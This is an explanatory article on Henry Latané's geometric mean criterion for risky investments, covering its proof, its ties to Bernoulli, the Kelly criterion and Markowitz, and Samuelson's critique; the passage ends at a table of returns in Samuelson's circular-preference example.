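# Latané's geometric mean criterion for choosing among risky ventures

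## What rule did Latané propose, and why does it work?

Latané's geometric mean criterion is a rule for choosing among investments or gambles with uncertain results. It is meant for someone who puts all their wealth into one option and reinvests everything after each round, for many rounds. Under the rule, they pick the option whose possible returns have the highest geometric mean, an average found by multiplying the returns instead of adding them. Over enough rounds, that option will almost certainly leave them richer than any other specified option would have.

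The economist Henry Latané worked out the rule in his 1957 doctoral thesis at the University of North Carolina, *Rational Decision Making in Portfolio Management*. He published it in the 1959 article *Criteria for Choice Among Risky Ventures*, reprinted in a 2011 anthology on capital growth. John Kelly of Bell Labs had reached a parallel result about gambling in 1956, but Jasiulewicz and Kordecki (2013), in *Additive versus multiplicative parameters*, credit Latané with bringing the strategy into economics and finance.

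### Returns and their averages

Latané measured the result of a choice by its return, R, which is what one unit of wealth becomes after one period. A portfolio that costs $1,000, pays $40 in dividends and interest and then sells for $1,060 has a return of 1.10. A return of 1 means wealth is unchanged, and a return of 0 means all of it is lost. R never falls below zero because an investor can lose no more than the whole portfolio.

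Latané set out the returns in a payout matrix, a table with a row for each option, a column for each event that could affect the result, and the probability of each event. In his first example, portfolio A returns 1.10 in a prosperous year and 0.90 in a depressed one, while portfolio B returns 1.06 and 1.02. He admitted that filling in the table with sensible estimates is by far the hardest part of a portfolio manager's job, but he put that problem aside and asked how to choose once the table is full.

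The obvious way to choose between the portfolios is to compare their arithmetic means. The arithmetic mean, A, also called the expected value or expected return, is the probability-weighted average of the possible returns. If prosperity has a probability of 0.8, portfolio A's arithmetic mean is 0.8 × 1.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 1.06, and portfolio B's is 1.052.

The geometric mean, G, uses the same numbers differently. Each return goes to the power of its probability, and the results multiply together:

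G = R₁^p₁ × R₂^p₂ × …, or equivalently ln G = p₁ ln R₁ + p₂ ln R₂ + …

In the second form, the logarithm of G is the expected logarithm of the return, which is how Jasiulewicz and Kordecki define G. For portfolio A, G is 1.10^0.8 × 0.90^0.2, or about 1.057; for portfolio B it is about 1.052. Portfolio A also has the higher arithmetic mean. G can never exceed the arithmetic mean, and the gap between them widens as the returns vary more. Someone who gains 50 percent in one year and loses 50 percent in the next has an arithmetic mean return of 1 but is left with three quarters of the original money.

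G is a fixed property of the probability distribution. It is easy to confuse with the average compound return an investor earns over n rounds, which is the nth root of the total growth and depends on luck. The expected value of that return is higher than G and, as Jasiulewicz and Kordecki note, only approaches G as the number of rounds grows. For example, a coin that returns 1.75 on heads and 0.75 on tails has a G of about 1.146, but its expected average compound return is 1.25 over one toss, 1.198 over two and 1.147 over a hundred.

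Economists often also use a utility function, which gives the value a person places on each level of wealth. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes. Suppose someone with $1 can bet it on a fair coin and end with $2 or nothing. The expected value is $1 with or without the bet. If this person's utility is 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 and 3 for $2, betting has an expected utility of 1.5 and declining has an expected utility of 1.

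### From the goal to the criterion

Latané's goal for the investor is the greatest possible wealth at the end of n periods, with n large. This goal cannot guide the choice, because which option achieves it depends on events that have not happened yet. The investor therefore needs a subgoal that can be reached as soon as the payout matrix is complete. Latané proposed the maximum chance subgoal, which is to have the greatest probability, P', of ending with more wealth than any other specified option would give. The criterion for comparing options is then G, the geometric mean. The investor also needs a method for making G as large as possible, which for a portfolio manager means finding the right split between stocks and bonds.

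Latané required a rational subgoal to take account of the whole payout matrix and to be "logically coupled" with the goal. Minimax, the policy of choosing the option with the best worst case, fails the first requirement because it ignores every favourable outcome. He allowed that it makes sense against an opponent who controls events and wants to do as much damage as possible, as in much of game theory. Chance events such as coin tosses and business cycles involve no such opponent. Maximax, the gambler's policy of looking only at the best case, also fails the first requirement because it ignores all the other outcomes.

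Minimum variance uses the whole matrix, but Latané objected that it can lead to options that could not reach the goal. For example, suppose the choice is between keeping one's money in hand and a bet that returns 1.02 times the stake on heads and 1.01 times on tails. Minimum variance favors keeping the money, which has no variance, even though the bet leaves its holder richer whichever way the coin falls.

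These rejections are convincing, but they do not single out P'. Latané declined to define "logically coupled" rigorously, he counted maximizing expected value as coupled with the goal too, and he left room for further subgoals. His case for P' over expected value therefore has to rest on what happens when choices repeat and their effects accumulate.

Latané also wanted a criterion that does not depend on anyone's personal utility function. P' meets this demand because one needs to know only which of two fortunes is larger to compute it. Two people with different attitudes to risk will therefore get the same P' from the same matrix, provided both prefer more money to less. Latané argued that someone who maximizes expected utility will either choose the option with the highest P' or choose one that is almost certain to be worth less in the long run.

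He illustrated this with the double-or-nothing bet above, repeated n times with everything staked each time. Expected utility grows to 1.5^n, while the chance of having anything left shrinks to 1 in 2^n. After ten tosses, these are about 58 and 1 in 1,024. The example assumes a person whose utility triples every time their wealth doubles, which Latané conceded may not be realistic. It shows that expected utility and P' can conflict, but not whether a person with that unusual utility function is mistaken to take the bets. The economist Paul Samuelson later attacked the rule on this ground.

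Latané treated how people actually choose as a separate subject in *Individual Risk Preference in Portfolio Selection* (1960). Students at the University of North Carolina and Duke University filled in a questionnaire, choosing either risky or standard portfolios in a model based on estimated payouts and the probability of a bad year. He proposed four hypotheses about the appeal of low-risk investments with high returns and of premiums that attract the gambling instinct, and used a geometric measure to mark the limits of each person's risk preference.

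### The coin game

Latané devised a game in his thesis to show arithmetic and geometric means in conflict. A gambler stakes all their wealth on tickets of the same colour at every toss of a fair coin.

| Option | Heads | Tails | A | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2.50 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Blue | 2.25 | 0.50 | 1.375 | 1.061 |
| Green | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.146 |
| Black | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.015 | 1.015 |
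| No bet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A minimax player would choose black, and a maximax player would choose red. Blue has the highest arithmetic mean, so choosing another colour for even one toss lowers the expected value of the final fortune. Green has the highest geometric mean.

After a hundred tosses, green has a much higher median result than blue but a much lower expected value. At the median, 50 heads and 50 tails, a dollar on blue grows to about $361 and a dollar on green to about $800,000. Blue's expected value is about $68 trillion, roughly 14,000 times green's $4.9 billion.

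Both sets of figures are correct. Blue's expected value comes almost entirely from extremely lucky runs. About half of it comes from runs with 82 or more heads, which have a probability of around 3 in 100 billion.

Latané worked out when blue beats green. With h heads in n tosses, a dollar on blue becomes 2.25^h × 0.50^(n−h) and a dollar on green becomes 1.75^h × 0.75^(n−h). Taking logarithms and solving for h/n shows that blue leads only if heads make up more than about 61.7 percent of the tosses. In a hundred tosses, that means at least 62 heads, which has a probability of 0.0105.

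The advantage of green takes time to appear. For each colour, the table below gives the probability of finishing ahead of all the others.

| Tosses | Red | Blue | Green | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.988 | 0.002 |

Green cannot come first on a single toss, since red wins on heads and black on tails. With two tosses, green wins if the coin lands heads once and tails once. With three, green again cannot win, because blue beats it on two heads and one head is too few for it to overtake black. With four, green can come first again, but with a probability well under one half. P' is therefore an unreliable guide over a few tosses, and Latané did not claim otherwise, since his theorem concerns large n.

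### Why the higher geometric mean wins

The proof turns a product into a sum. Suppose two options, 1 and 2, have geometric means G₁ and G₂, with G₁ the larger, and suppose for now that neither can return zero. Two people start with equal wealth, and each holds one of the options for n rounds. The ratio of their final fortunes is the product of the ratios of their returns in each round. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

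ln(W₁/W₂) = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

where each D is the logarithm of option 1's return in that round minus the logarithm of option 2's. The first person is ahead exactly when this sum is positive.

Each D has the same expected value, d = ln G₁ − ln G₂, because the expected logarithm of a return is ln G. G₁ is larger than G₂, so d is positive. The rounds are independent, so by the law of large numbers the average of the Ds approaches d as n grows. The probability that this average is positive, and therefore that the first person leads, approaches 1.

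Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average strays far from its expected value, quantifies the last step. If s is the standard deviation of D, the chance that the first person is not ahead after n rounds is at most s²/(nd²), which shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small d is. The argument holds even if the two options are dependent within a round, as blue and green are because they depend on the same coin.

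An option that can return zero needs separate treatment, because zero has no finite logarithm. The option's G is zero, and the holder keeps any money only if it never returns zero. For red, the probability of this is 1 in 2^n.

With a short list of options, the one with the highest G will also beat all the others at once with a probability that approaches 1, because the sum of its chances of losing to each rival still approaches 0. With an infinite list, the wording "any other specified option" matters, because the theorem guarantees victory only over a rival named in advance. An investor who can mix stocks and bonds in any proportion, for example, will nearly always find in hindsight that some slightly different mixture would have done better.

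*The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) applies the same mathematics to biology and gives a stronger version of the result. For almost every sequence of outcomes, the strategy with the highest geometric mean eventually outgrows any other, including strategies that change over time, and a population that follows it comes to dominate. The paper adds that a different strategy may do better over a finite horizon, and that the arithmetic mean may be the better aim over a single step. This qualification also fits the coin game.

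### What the proof assumes

Latané assumed that the investor faces the same payout matrix every year and reinvests all returns. He treated both assumptions as simplifications to relax later in the thesis. The sum of the Ds still grows if the matrix changes from year to year, as long as one choice keeps a clear advantage in ln G and the fluctuations stay bounded. The rounds also don't have to be completely independent.

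Reinvestment matters far more, because the case for G depends on wealth that compounds. Suppose a gambler instead stakes exactly $1 on every toss, puts any winnings aside and replaces any losses from another source. The total gain is now the sum of the separate gains so, by the same law of large numbers, the option with the highest arithmetic mean will almost certainly be ahead in the end. That option is blue, which earns an average of 37.5 cents a toss, compared with 25 cents for green.

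Latané also assumed that the gambler can play only one game at a time. He noted that someone who could play many independent games at once could pursue the highest expected utility without much danger of losing everything. His rule is for the risks that remain after diversification.

The number of rounds that counts as a long run depends on the size of d compared with s. For green against blue, d is 0.077 and s is 0.328, and green leads with a probability of 0.83 after ten tosses, 0.94 after fifty and 0.99 after a hundred. Ordinary portfolios can be much closer together. In Latané's first example, again with a 0.8 probability of prosperity, portfolio A has the higher geometric mean, but its probability of being ahead of portfolio B after fifty years is only about 0.71. Raising that probability to roughly 0.98 would take about 800 years.

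Latané's periods need not be years. A floor trader might count in days, and a life insurance company might look fifty years ahead or more. He also argued that the horizon moves forward as time passes, so an investor who always plans for the next hundred periods effectively has infinitely many. This is hard to accept, because at each moment the investor is still comparing fortunes a hundred periods away, and the probability that the better option is ahead by then is still the probability for a hundred periods.

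### Bernoulli's logarithm

The rule needs no long run for a person whose utility rises with the logarithm of wealth. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people judge a gamble by the utility of its results and not by their price. The central hypothesis of his paper, which appeared in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), is that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. A ducat therefore adds half as much utility for someone with twice the fortune. If dx is the small gain, x the present wealth and b a constant, the added utility is b dx/x, and summing these additions gives a logarithmic utility function.

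Bernoulli derived from this a method for valuing a gamble. He added each possible gain to the existing fortune, raised each total to the power of its probability, and multiplied the results. The product is the geometric mean of the possible final fortunes. It is also the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure fortune that the person values as much as the gamble. In one of his examples, two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on an even bet. Each will end with 50 or 150, and the geometric mean is the square root of 50 × 150, a little under 87. Playing this fair game is therefore as bad for each of them as losing more than 13 ducats. For a player who starts with 200 ducats, the same stake is equivalent to losing only about 6.

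The rule also favours spreading risk. In an example from Bernoulli, a merchant has 4,000 ducats at home and 8,000 ducats' worth of goods to bring across the sea, where one ship in ten is lost. Bernoulli calculated that the goods are worth 6,751 ducats to the merchant if they all travel in one ship, and 7,033 if he divides them equally between two.

When someone invests an entire fortune W in one venture, the possible final fortunes are W multiplied by each possible return. Their geometric mean is W × G, where G is the geometric mean of the returns. Ranking ventures by G is therefore the same as ranking them by expected logarithmic utility. Latané pointed this out in his thesis and appended an excerpt from Bernoulli's paper.

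P' justifies choosing the highest G only over many rounds, but it does so whatever the investor's utility function. Bernoulli's argument applies over any number of rounds, but only to an investor with logarithmic utility. In a single toss of the coin game, for example, Green has no chance of finishing first, but an investor with logarithmic utility would still choose it and would value it as highly as a certain gain of 14.6 percent.

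## How does it relate to the Kelly criterion and to Markowitz's portfolio theory?

John Kelly reached the same quantity as Latané, the expected logarithm of the return, through communication theory. Claude Shannon, his colleague at Bell Labs, had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information and proved that suitable coding lets people send messages at that rate with as few errors as they like. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) looked for a meaning the rate could have without coding.

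Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that gives him the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams while he can still bet at even odds. If the wire is never wrong, he can stake everything and double his money every time. If it is sometimes wrong, staking everything still gives him the highest expected wealth, but a single error leaves him with nothing. Kelly therefore had the gambler stake a fixed fraction of his wealth on each game, and asked which fraction makes the money grow fastest.

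### The Kelly stake

Let p be the probability that the wire is right and f the fraction staked. A win multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so after W wins and L losses each starting dollar has become (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L. Over many bets the share of wins approaches p, by the law of large numbers, and the average growth in the logarithm of wealth per bet approaches

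g = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

The slope of g with respect to f is p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f). It is zero when f = 2p − 1, which is the Kelly stake at even odds. For other odds, *Geometric Mean Maximization* (Estrada, 2010) gives the stake as the edge divided by the odds. The edge is the expected gain per dollar staked, and the odds are the profit on a winning dollar. An even chance of winning $1.40 or losing $1 has an edge of $0.20, so the gambler should stake 0.20/1.40, or about 14 percent, of their capital.

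If the wire is right 60 percent of the time, the Kelly stake is 20 percent of wealth. In the table below, each possible stake is a row of a payout matrix, and s is the standard deviation of the return.

| Stake | Win (0.6) | Loss (0.4) | A | s | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.098 | 1.015 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.196 | 1.020 |
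| 30% | 1.30 | 0.70 | 1.06 | 0.294 | 1.015 |
| 40% | 1.40 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 0.392 | 0.998 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.980 | 0 |

Kelly's g is the logarithm of G, so the stake in the row with the highest geometric mean is also the Kelly stake. At that stake, wealth grows by about 2 percent a bet. At a stake of 40 percent, expected wealth rises by 8 percent a bet, but G is just below 1, so the gambler will almost certainly lose nearly everything in the end. The break-even stake, where G equals 1, is about 39 percent.

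### What Kelly and Latané each added

Kelly's gambler decides how much to stake on a given bet, while Latané's investor decides which portfolio to hold with all his money. The two decisions overlap because a portfolio can include cash, so choosing a portfolio can also mean choosing how much to risk. Latané's own last step was to find the best split between stocks and bonds.

Kelly also measured what information is worth. When the gambler bets at even odds on the more likely outcome, his highest possible growth rate, in doublings per bet, is exactly Shannon's transmission rate for his wire. A wire that is right 60 percent of the time carries 0.029 bits per game, so his wealth grows by a factor of 2^0.029 per game, which is the 1.020 in the table. Kelly extended this to races with many horses. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should spread all his wealth over the horses in proportion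 to their chances, whatever the posted odds. A horse with a 30 percent chance gets 30 percent of the money. A private signal then adds its transmission rate to the growth rate. If the bookmaker does take a cut, the gambler should hold some money back, and may still back some horses at an expected loss because they pay when his other bets fail.

Kelly's conclusion about the long run is also stronger than Latané's. In a game that never ends, a gambler who bets the Kelly stake will eventually get ahead of anyone using a different fixed fraction and stay ahead, with probability 1. Latané's P' only concerns who is ahead at a chosen date, though an investor can calculate it for any number of rounds. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

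Neither Latané's argument nor Kelly's depends on logarithmic utility. Kelly wrote that his criterion had nothing to do with the value a gambler puts on money, and that he used logarithms because they add up over repeated bets. Like Latané, he made an exception for gamblers who do not reinvest their winnings.

### The order of discovery and the names

Kelly had at least one predecessor besides Bernoulli. Estrada notes that John Burr Williams recommended the geometric mean in 1936 to speculators who keep risking their capital and profits. Kelly's paper came out in 1956, a year before Latané's thesis. Estrada treats Kelly's and Latané's discoveries as independent, and Latané does not mention Kelly in the opening chapter of his thesis, where he sets out the rule. The statistician Leo Breiman's 1961 paper, *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, built on Kelly's paper and did not cite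 Latané.

Gamblers know the rule as the Kelly criterion, partly because the mathematician Edward Thorp introduced it to them in his 1962 blackjack book *Beat the Dealer*. Writers on finance also call it the geometric mean strategy, capital growth theory or the growth-optimal portfolio, and information theorists call it log-optimum investment. Latané's own term, the maximum chance portfolio, did not catch on, and even the anthology that reprinted his article has Kelly's name in its title.

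Rubinstein (2006), in *A History of the Theory of Investments*, complains that financial ideas are seldom named after the first person to have them. One of his examples is Williams, whose 1938 book contained the Modigliani-Miller theorem, about how companies finance themselves, 20 years before Modigliani and Miller published it.

### Breiman's theorems

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who stake fixed fractions, and he left open whether someone who varies the stake could do better. Breiman allowed rivals to change their bets in any way based on past results. He assumed that the same game repeats in independent rounds, each with a finite number of possible outcomes.

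His theorem on long-run wealth compares a gambler who maximizes the expected logarithm of his wealth in every round with a rival who starts with the same amount. With probability 1, the ratio of the rival's fortune to the gambler's converges to a finite limit, whose expected value is at most 1. The limit is zero if the rival gives up an infinite total of expected logarithmic growth and never makes a bet that could wipe him out. These results hold whether or not the game is favourable.

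In the game with p = 0.6, someone who always stakes 30 percent gives up about 0.0054 of logarithmic growth per bet compared with someone who always stakes 20 percent, so the total shortfall grows without limit. Someone who stakes 30 percent for the first hundred bets and then switches to 20 percent gives up a total of 0.54, and with a lucky start could stay ahead of the constant 20 percent bettor forever.

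Breiman's other theorem concerns the expected number of rounds it takes to reach a target fortune. It requires a favourable game, meaning one in which some strategy makes wealth grow without limit with probability 1. It also requires that the possible logarithmic returns under the best strategy are not all whole-number multiples of a single number. This second condition is mild, since for a biased coin it fails only at certain irrational probabilities. As the target grows, the expected number of extra rounds a rival strategy needs approaches the total logarithmic growth it gives up, divided by the highest possible growth rate. The hundred bets at 30 percent therefore add about 27 bets to the number needed to reach a very large target.

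Breiman's theorem covers only distant targets, so Estrada goes further than the theorem in saying that the rule reaches any target in the shortest time. Someone with $90 who wants $100 has no reason to stake 20 percent, or $18, when a $10 win would be enough. Breiman could not find the fastest strategy for a given target, but he conjectured that the gambler should use the Kelly stake until the target is close and then bet just enough to reach it.

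Comparing fortunes, as Breiman did, is a stricter test than comparing growth rates. Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, point out that a fortune that stays at 1 and a fortune that equals e^√n after n rounds both have a long-run growth rate of zero, although after 10,000 rounds the second is e^100 times as large. They extended Breiman's result on wealth to returns with any distribution that has a finite mean.

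In *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (1988), Algoet and Cover dropped the assumption that the rounds are independent and identically distributed. Their investor chooses the portfolio with the highest expected logarithmic return each period, given what is known at the time. However the market behaves, no other strategy can keep overtaking this one by an exponentially growing factor. The investor must still know the right probabilities each period.

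### The link to Markowitz

Harry Markowitz's 1952 portfolio theory compares portfolios by the mean and variance of their returns. A portfolio is efficient if no other offers a higher mean for the same variance, or a lower variance for the same mean. The efficient portfolios form a curve, the mean-variance frontier, and investors choose a point on it according to their taste for risk. Latané wanted an objective way to choose that point.

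The geometric mean provides one because it depends largely on the same two numbers. Suppose a return is equally likely to be A + s or A − s. Its mean is A, its standard deviation is s, and

G = √((A + s)(A − s)) = √(A² − s²)

For other distributions, one can approximate ln R near A by ln A + (R − A)/A − (R − A)²/(2A²). The middle term averages out to zero, and the average of (R − A)² is the variance, which leaves

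ln G ≈ ln A − s²/(2A²)

Markowitz suggested this approximation in his 1959 book, which has a chapter on returns in the long run. It works well for ordinary investments. Estrada tested it on the monthly returns of 48 national stock markets and found that it was never off by more than 0.14 percentage points a month. The approximation fails when a return can come close to zero. For red in Latané's coin game, A and s are both 1.25, and it gives a G of about 0.76 when the true value is 0.

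The formula shows why growth peaks partway along the frontier. In the table of stakes above, doubling the stake doubles the expected gain but quadruples the variance. The gain in A outweighs the loss from variance only up to a stake of 20 percent. Every row is efficient in Markowitz's sense because a higher mean always comes with a higher variance. Mean and variance alone therefore give no reason to reject a stake of 40 percent or even 100 percent. According to Estrada, Markowitz advised against holding any portfolio with a higher mean and variance than the growth-optimal one, but accepted that some investors would choose a point below it, giving up growth for stability.

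### Estrada's comparison

Estrada compared the growth-optimal portfolio with the one that has the highest Sharpe ratio, which is the expected return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation. He used monthly dollar returns up to June 2008 for 22 developed stock markets, 26 emerging ones and five broad asset classes, and allowed no borrowing or short selling. The growth-optimal portfolios were more concentrated. In June 2008, for example, the growth-optimal portfolio of developed markets held five countries, with 56 percent of the money in Hong Kong, while the Sharpe-ratio portfolio held eleven.

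Estrada formed the portfolios from data up to June 1998 and tracked how $100 invested in each would have performed over ten years.

| Investments | Sharpe ratio: final value | Growth-optimal: final value | Sharpe ratio: annual volatility | Growth-optimal: annual volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed markets | $188 | $250 | 16.8% | 20.7% |
| Emerging markets | $402 | $422 | 15.2% | 28.4% |
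| Asset classes | $156 | $132 | 11.7% | 15.0% |

When he recalculated the portfolios halfway through, the growth-optimal version finished ahead in all three groups. This is weak evidence for the rule, since all six comparisons come from the same decade. The emerging-market investor also earned only $20 more, with almost twice the volatility, and lost 36 percent in one month.

The ban on borrowing also affects the comparison. Estrada calculated that an investor who borrowed at the risk-free rate could match the expected growth of the growth-optimal portfolios with less volatility by putting an average of about 140 percent of their wealth into the Sharpe-ratio portfolios. If Markowitz's approximation holds and investors can borrow without limit at that rate, the growth-optimal portfolio is itself a mixture of the Sharpe-ratio portfolio and cash or debt. Both rules then lead to the same portfolio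 of risky assets, and the investor only has to decide how much to stake on it, which is Kelly's question.

### Fractional Kelly

Full Kelly stakes can be large and the results volatile. Estrada notes that this led to fractional Kelly strategies, in which the bettor stakes a fixed share of the Kelly amount, often half. In the game with p = 0.6, half Kelly means staking 10 percent of wealth, which halves the standard deviation but reduces growth only from 2.0 to 1.5 percent a bet. For any bet with a small edge, half the Kelly stake gives roughly three quarters of the full Kelly growth, and double the Kelly stake gives roughly none.

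Half Kelly also protects against overconfidence. Suppose the gambler believes p is 0.6 but it is really 0.55. At a stake of 20 percent his money very slowly shrinks, while at 10 percent it grows by 0.5 percent a bet. If p is really 0.65, his money grows by 2.5 percent a bet at the 10 percent stake, compared with 4.1 percent at the 20 percent stake.

Errors that are equally likely to go either way therefore do not favour half Kelly on growth alone, because expected logarithmic growth for a given stake depends only on the average value of p, which here is still 0.6. The growth argument for half Kelly holds only if errors lean towards optimism. This is reasonable to expect, because people bet when their estimate looks better than the odds, and such estimates are more often too high than too low. At even odds, half Kelly is the stake a full Kelly gambler would choose after averaging his estimate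 with the 50 percent implied by the odds.

Investors can apply the same idea by keeping part of their money in cash. Estrada's asset-class portfolio shows how large the errors in estimated growth can be. In June 1998 the growth-optimal choice was to hold only US stocks, which were estimated from past returns to grow by 19.3 percent a year. Over the next ten years they grew by 2.8 percent a year.

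## Was Samuelson right to call the rule a fallacy?

Samuelson was right to reject the claim he attacked, but that claim goes further than Latané's rule. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971), he accepted Latané's theorem that someone who always chooses the highest geometric mean is "virtually certain" to end a long sequence of investments with more wealth, and therefore more utility, than someone who chooses differently. He rejected the "false corollary" that the rule gives every investor the highest, or nearly the highest, expected utility over a long horizon.

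Samuelson returned to the subject in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), which he wrote almost entirely in words of one syllable. He conceded in the opening sentence that someone who maximizes the mean logarithm of wealth "will, with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me".

The concession and the denial are compatible because the chance of finishing ahead doesn't depend on the size of the lead, while expected utility does. A homeowner who buys fire insurance will probably end up poorer than one who doesn't, but may still be right to buy it.

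### The proof for power utility

Samuelson's counterexample is an investor whose utility is W^γ/γ, where W is final wealth and γ is any fixed nonzero number. An investor with a lower γ dislikes risk more. As γ approaches zero, the investor's choices approach those of someone with logarithmic utility.

Suppose this investor starts with $1 and holds the same portfolio for T independent periods. Final wealth is the product of the T returns. With independent returns, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values, so

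expected utility = (E[R^γ])^T / γ

where E[R^γ] is the expected value of R^γ in one period. T appears only as an exponent, so it cannot change the ranking of the portfolios. The best portfolio for one period is also the best for a million, and it is generally not the one with the highest G.

The investor's certainty equivalent is (E[R^γ])^(1/γ) for one period, and that number raised to the power T for T periods. The one-period value is the arithmetic mean if γ is 1 and approaches the geometric mean G as γ approaches zero. If two portfolios have different one-period certainty equivalents, the ratio of the larger to the smaller grows exponentially with the number of periods, so choosing the wrong portfolio costs this investor more over a longer horizon.

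### Tom, Dick and Harriet

Samuelson used an example of three investors to illustrate the argument in letters to William Ziemba, a professor of financial modeling who favoured the Kelly criterion. After Samuelson's death, Ziemba described the example and replied to it in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016).

The investors can hold cash, which returns 1, and a stock that returns 4 or 0.25 with equal probability. Tom's utility is the square root of his wealth, Dick's is the logarithm of his, and Harriet's is −1/w, where w is her wealth. Their values of γ are 1/2, 0 and −1. An investor who puts a share x into the stock has a return of 1 + 3x or 1 − 0.75x. Setting the slope of expected utility to zero gives

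(1 + 3x)/(1 − 0.75x) = 4^(1/(1 − γ))

The right-hand side is 16 for Tom, 4 for Dick and 2 for Harriet, so the best fractions of their wealth to hold in stock are 1, 1/2 and 2/9. The table gives each person's certainty equivalent per period. Dick's equals G.

| Stock share | Good return | Bad return | Tom | Dick | Harriet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2/9 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
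| 1/2 | 2.50 | 0.63 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

Harriet values Dick's portfolio no more highly than cash. Its certainty equivalent for her is 1 over both 20 and 100 periods, while that of her own choice is about 8.2 over 20 periods and about 38,000 over 100. Yet the probability that Dick is richer than Harriet rises from 0.75 after 20 periods to 0.96 after 100.

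Harriet objects to Dick's portfolio because of its rare bad runs. Her utility is −1/w, so she wants to minimize the expected value of 1/w. If she held Dick's portfolio for 20 periods, about 63 percent of that expected value would come from runs with 16 or more bad periods, which have only a 0.6 percent chance of occurring.

Samuelson expressed the harm as a loss of starting wealth. For Harriet, holding Dick's portfolio for one period is as bad as losing 10 percent of her money and then investing the rest her own way. Over 20 periods the loss is 88 percent. Tom, who would rather hold only stock, happens to lose the same percentages if he follows Dick.

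Ziemba objects that Tom is overbetting and will eventually go bankrupt, but in this example he won't, because his return is never zero and his G is exactly 1. His median fortune stays at its starting level, while his expected fortune more than doubles every period. Most people would dislike that trade-off, but of the choices available to Tom, it gives him the highest expected utility.

### Two other routes to the rule

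Some defenders of the rule proposed maximizing the expected average compound return, which leads to the highest G as the horizon grows. Samuelson called this criterion arbitrary. The average compound return over T periods is W^(1/T), so maximizing its expected value is the same as maximizing expected utility with γ = 1/T. In the example above, the best portfolio under this criterion is all stock over one or two periods, 69 percent stock over four, 56 percent over ten and 51 percent over a hundred. It approaches Dick's choice only because the dislike of risk implied by the criterion grows with the horizon. There is no obvious reason why someone's attitude to risk should depend on T in this way.

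A subtler argument uses the central limit theorem to justify choosing a portfolio by only the mean and variance of log wealth. The logarithm of final wealth is a sum of many independent terms, so its distribution approaches a normal curve once suitably rescaled, and wealth itself looks log-normal. Merton and Samuelson (1974), in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*, showed that this argument mishandles the limits, because the approximation works in the middle of the distribution but expected utility can depend on the extremes.

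If Harriet holds Dick's portfolio, the log-normal formula gives a certainty equivalent of 0.983 per period, when the true value is 1. After 100 periods it gives 0.18, and the true value is still 1. The error has little effect on her choice, which is 21.7 percent stock under the formula instead of 22.2 percent, but it doesn't go away as periods are added.

Merton and Samuelson also found a case where the approximation is valid. If one divides a fixed horizon, such as a year, into more and more independent trading periods, the log-normal limit holds and investors can choose from a frontier of means and variances.

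### Did Latané make this claim?

Latané claimed in his thesis that anyone who departs from the rule to maximize expected utility will almost certainly end up with less in the long run, and Samuelson conceded this. Latané did not claim there that the rule maximizes everyone's expected utility. The gambler in his double-or-nothing example maximizes expected utility by breaking the rule. Latané also noted that his proof applies to returns in money, not utility.

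One passage in the thesis is easier to misread. Latané wrote that maximizing utility and maximizing the value of a portfolio need not conflict unless the investor prefers less wealth to more. This is true when the outcomes are known, but not when the investor has to choose between gambles.

The 1959 article may have been less careful. The economist Michael Stutzer suggested to Ziemba that Samuelson had in mind a claim or conjecture in that article, probably in a footnote. Stutzer added that later readers misused Samuelson's criticism to discredit other, sound results about growth.

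Other supporters of the rule did overstate it. *A Comment on Geometric Mean Portfolios* (1978) corrects Vander Weide, Peterson and Maier, who had claimed in 1977 that the rule maximizes the probability of exceeding a given level of wealth in a fixed time. Samuelson's example refutes this claim. Someone with $1 who needs $3 after one period has an even chance of getting it with the stock alone and none with Dick's portfolio.

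The dispute continued in the *Journal of Banking & Finance*. Tsvi Ophir published an article on the geometric mean principle in 1978, and Latané replied the same year in *The geometric-mean principle revisited*. Ophir responded in 1979, and Samuelson's paper in short words directly followed Ophir's in the same volume.

An earlier objection of Samuelson's applies more directly to Latané's maximum chance subgoal. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson pointed out that choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off can lead to circular preferences. Suppose three events are equally likely, and options A, B and C have these returns:

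| Option | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

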